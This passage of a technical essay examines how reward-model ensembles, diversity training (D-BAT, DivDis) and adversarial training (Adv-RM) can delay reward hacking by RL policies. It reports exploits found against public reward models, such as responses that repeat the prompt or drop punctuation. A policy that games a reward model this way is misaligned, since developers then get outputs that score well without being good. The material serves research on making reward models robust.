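| 12 and −8 | 0.13 | 4.00 | 3.87 |

One ensemble can look far more diverse than another and fit a preference pair equally well, even though one of its members prefers the wrong response by a wide margin. Jeffares and colleagues call it learner collusion when members shift their outputs in opposite directions and the shifts cancel in the mean. The cancellation holds on the training data but generalises poorly to new inputs.

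One study compared joint and independent training for eight image-network architectures on ImageNet, with three to ten members per ensemble. Independent training gave higher accuracy in every comparison, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

Zhai and colleagues' ranking loss also depends only on the mean margin, so individual members could get worse without raising the loss, as long as the mean margin stays the same. The ensemble's held-out accuracy did not fall, which is mildly reassuring, but each member's own accuracy would be a more direct check. A developer can also give each member its own ranking loss and add a diversity term, so that any member that prefers the wrong response is penalized directly.

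Even then, the diversity term should use margins or centred scores, or members could look diverse merely because their offsets for a prompt differ.

### The cost to accurate networks

Giving members separate losses does not remove a second problem, which is that encouraging diversity can make an ensemble worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers, adding diversity terms of varying strength to the members' average loss. One term, for example, rewarded variance in the probabilities that members gave to the correct class. Encouraging diversity helped ensembles of small networks such as ResNet 8 but consistently hurt ensembles of larger ones such as ResNet 18. Discouraging diversity often did not hurt the ensembles of larger networks.

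Abe and colleagues argue that training members to disagree hurts large networks because most of these networks' predictions are already confident and correct. If five members each give the right answer a probability of 0.99, they can only differ much if some become less accurate. When one member drops to 0.5, the average falls to 0.89 and the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

Even when diversity does not make members worse, pursuing it can mean giving up larger gains from stronger members. From a pool of 304 networks, Abe and colleagues built over 1,000 ensembles, some of which mixed architectures. Mixing helped slightly, but using more powerful networks helped far more, even though their predictions were more alike. The result was similar for the T5 reward models on TL;DR, where one T5-large beat five separately pretrained T5-base models under best-of-n. *RewardUQ* found that a reward model's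 size and starting checkpoint mattered most for accuracy and calibration, though it did not optimise a policy.

These results may transfer only partly to reward models, which are rarely so accurate. The T5-XL models got 71.4% of TL;DR comparisons right, which leaves more room to disagree without losing accuracy. Abe and colleagues also measured performance on fixed test sets, whereas policy training can exploit an ensemble's worst mistakes. An ensemble that is slightly less accurate on ordinary pairs could still be harder to exploit.

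They studied only diversity in predictions, not in weights or features, so their experiments don't cover Zhai and colleagues' term. They also note that earlier work found benefits when extra training data were available. With such data, members can be trained to disagree on the extra examples instead of on the preference pairs.

### Disagreement on unlabelled data

The method in Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, called D-BAT, trains members one after another. The first trains normally. The second minimises its usual loss on the labelled data plus α times an agreement term on unlabelled data,

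−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to one of two labels. The expression in brackets is the chance that they would give different labels if each drew one at random from its own probabilities.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Suppose colour and shape predict the label equally well in training and the first model uses only colour. The second will then use only shape if the unlabelled data combine colours and shapes in new ways.

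The table shows test accuracy on image tasks, in per cent. In the first three, a shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly but is useless in the test. The D-BAT figures are for the better of two models, chosen by validation accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training, unlabelled data from the test distribution | D-BAT, same data | Ordinary training, unlabelled data from elsewhere | D-BAT, same data |
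|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digits joined to clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digits joined to vehicles | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Tumour detection | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |
| Household objects | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |

The gains range from very large to none, and unlabelled data from elsewhere usually helped less. The loss in ordinary accuracy can be small. On a five-class image task, an ensemble of four D-BAT models reached 91.2%, compared with 92.0% for an ordinary ensemble, and was much less confident about unfamiliar images.

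DivDis, introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), trains several heads on one shared network at the same time. Each head learns to fit the labels, while a penalty discourages mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on unlabelled data. Mutual information is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues aim for independence because a head that always contradicts another still relies on the same features. An optional term keeps each head's mix of predicted labels near a chosen distribution, so that a head can't satisfy the penalty by giving the same answer to every input.

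DivDis then selects one head instead of averaging them all. Lee and colleagues label a few examples on which the heads disagree most, usually 16, and keep the head that gets the most right. In one test, the background of a bird photograph perfectly predicted the bird's type in training but not in testing. DivDis reached 82.4% on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble the same way gave only 36.0%, so the labels helped much only when the heads had learned different features.

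Neither study trained a reward model or optimised a policy, so these percentages do not show how much either method would reduce reward hacking.

### One response that both members overrate

The earlier two-feature example shows what the methods might do for reward models. Any weights on quality (a) and list format (b) that add up to 2 fit its training pairs, but only (2, 0) gives the true value. Two ordinary members end near (1, 1), so both score the worthless list (a = 0, b = 5) at about 5 and the good plain answer (a = 2, b = 0) at about 2.

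D-BAT can treat "which response is better?" as the label. Suppose the unlabelled data contain only this pair, and the first member prefers the list with 95% probability. The agreement term is 2.40 if the second member agrees, but falls to 0.07 if the second member moves to weights (2, 0), while the loss on the training pairs stays the same.

Now suppose the unlabelled pair is a better plain answer (a = 3, b = 0) and a short worthless list (a = 0, b = 1). The first member correctly prefers the plain answer, so D-BAT pushes the second to prefer the list, for example with weights (0, 2). The table shows how each pair of members would score the original two responses.

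| Training of the members | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean score of the worthless list | Mean score of the good plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| D-BAT, on a pair that member 1 gets wrong | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2.5 | 3 |
| D-BAT, on a pair that member 1 gets right | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 7.5 | 1 |
| DivDis | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 5 | 2 |

D-BAT corrects the ensemble in one case and makes it worse in the other. Because of the same identification problem, the unlabelled data does not show which case applies.

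The DivDis row assumes that quality and format vary independently and by similar amounts in the unlabelled data. The two heads then rely on different features, but their mean is the same as the ordinary ensemble's. Their minimum can't rank the two responses either, since it scores both 0. One label on this pair is enough to identify the head with weights (2, 0), which scores every response correctly.

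D-BAT's results fit this pattern. On tumour detection, the better of the two models reached 93.1% and their average 91.9%. Pagliardini and colleagues report only the better model for the three tasks with a perfect shortcut. In these tests, the main benefit of training members to differ was getting one good model. A developer who keeps only that model has a better reward model but no ensemble, and a policy can still exploit its remaining mistakes.

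### Choosing the unlabelled responses

The best method also depends on how often the shortcut agrees with the right answer in the unlabelled data. If the list is the worse response in every unlabelled pair, a member that relies on quality and one that relies on format always disagree, which is what D-BAT trains for. If format is unrelated to quality, they disagree half the time, which suits DivDis. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) varied this proportion and found that neither method was best at every proportion. A developer cannot measure the proportion for a reward model without labelling some responses.

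The obvious source of unlabelled responses is a policy partway through optimisation, since members must score its outputs correctly. But Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when a model can tell the unlabelled data from the training data more easily than it can learn a new feature. If one language model wrote the preference pairs and another serves as the policy, the second member could learn to recognise the policy's style and reverse its preferences whenever that style appears. It would then disagree with the first member about the policy's good responses as well as its bad ones.

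A shared base model can also limit what the members learn. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which trains diverse classifiers on a fixed pretrained encoder, cannot recover a feature the encoder has discarded. The same would apply to reward model heads on a frozen base.

### Searching for responses that fool a member

Instead of collecting unlabelled responses, a developer can train a policy to find bad ones. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a method called Adv-RM. It uses a target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂, and trains an adversarial policy to maximise

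R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x),

where T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting policy's responses to prompt x. The search therefore looks for responses that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

They keep only responses for which this difference is unusually large, pair each with one of the starting policy's better responses, and label the adversarial response as rejected, so no human labels are needed. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeds.

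The search depends on disagreement, so it heavily penalizes a mistake that both models make. If both overrate a response by δ, the objective changes by δ − λδ, which is −9δ when λ = 10. The table applies this to the three invented replies from the first section, using the first two members' scores.

| Reply | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | −2.5 |
| Off-topic answer | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
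| Long-winded non-answer | 1.4 | 1.6 | −14.6 |

The adversarial policy would find the off-topic answer, which only the target overrates, but would rank even the sound answer above the long-winded one. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a response that all the reward models wrongly rate highly.

The large λ is still useful because it steers the search toward low-quality responses, not just ones that both models score well but by different amounts. In a test with synthetic labels, 93% of attacks on the training prompts succeeded with the large λ, compared with 16% when the two models had equal weights. An attack counted as successful only if the gold model scored the response in about the bottom 2.5% of the starting policy's range.

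Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three public reward models and had human judges check 50 response pairs for each. The attacks succeeded on 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Gemma, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model gave them to long text despite gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, as expected when the search rewards disagreement.

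### Policies trained on the repaired reward models

Unlike D-BAT and DivDis, Adv-RM has been tested in reinforcement learning. Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against reward models of the same size and compared Adv-RM with a single ordinary reward model, an ensemble's mean, and an ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

With human preference data, the policy trained against the Adv-RM model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. With synthetic labels, Adv-RM did at least as well as every alternative across three seeds. Most of the benefit came from delaying reward hacking, and peak quality rose only slightly. Adv-RM's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training.

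Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary reward model and policy training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, possibly because the pairs resembled one another.

The policy results show that removing mistakes specific to one reward model can delay overoptimisation, but not that the repaired model has fewer of the mistakes it shared with R₂. In the synthetic test, R₁ and R₂ had the same base and differed only in their random seed, so the search could not target mistakes they both inherited from that base. A second model from another family would expose more of these mistakes, but errors also correlate substantially across families.

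Replacing R₂ with an anchor would let the search find shared errors too. Bukharin and colleagues trace this idea to Dario Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 proposed searching for responses on which a reward model and human annotators disagree, but did not build such a system. Human judgements would be expensive at that scale. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues later trained a verifier adversarially on tasks such as grade-school maths, where a program can check the answers, but most open-ended prompts have no such check.

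### Changing the preference data

A developer who already knows about a shared mistake can add comparisons that correct it in every member. In the two-feature example, suppose the developer adds pairs in which both responses have the same format but the better one is higher by 1 in quality, and raters again choose it 88% of the time. The new pairs set the weight on quality at 2. The old pairs still require the weights to add up to 2, so the weight on format must be 0, and every member gives the worthless list its true value of 0.

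The members' error and disagreement both fall because only one answer now fits the data. The other methods try to increase disagreement, and a developer who judged ensembles by their diversity would wrongly conclude that this method had made the ensemble worse.

The correction's precision depends on the number of new pairs. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the estimated weight on format has a standard error of 0.14, so the worthless list's score would typically be off by about 0.7. With 10,000 of each, the typical error in the score falls to 0.2. Members trained on the same pairs would also share this error, although it is far smaller than the original error of 5.

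Some useful training pairs need no new labels. RRM, which Bukharin and colleagues used as another baseline, pairs a response to a prompt with a random response to a different prompt. The random response may be just as long and well formatted, but it does not answer the original prompt. If both were the preferred responses in their original pairs, any difference in format is due to chance, so a reward model has to rely on relevance.

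Bukharin and colleagues tried adding two to five times the original number of pairs in this way. They found that RRM was a strong baseline under reinforcement learning but that training was much more stable with Adv-RM, and they suggest combining the two. RRM can correct a mistake that every member makes, but it mainly teaches relevance. Its rejected examples would look quite different from an on-topic answer that is slightly worse but better formatted.

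Bharadwaj and colleagues instead used extra pairs, described earlier, that targeted specific features. They tested the retrained models on comparisons but did not train a policy against them.

Correcting the data can also push every member too far the other way. Suppose a developer adds pairs of equally good responses to the original pairs, and the plain version wins 60% of the time. The weight on format then becomes −0.4 for every member, and the weight on quality rises to 2.4. A good answer in list format (a = 2, b = 2) scores 4.0, while an equally good plain one scores 4.8. The penalty on padded answers, described earlier, seems to be a case of this, and Fein and colleagues cite other work in which attempts to remove length bias often overcorrected. All four newer models they tested overcorrected in the same way, so comparing the models with each other did not reveal the error.
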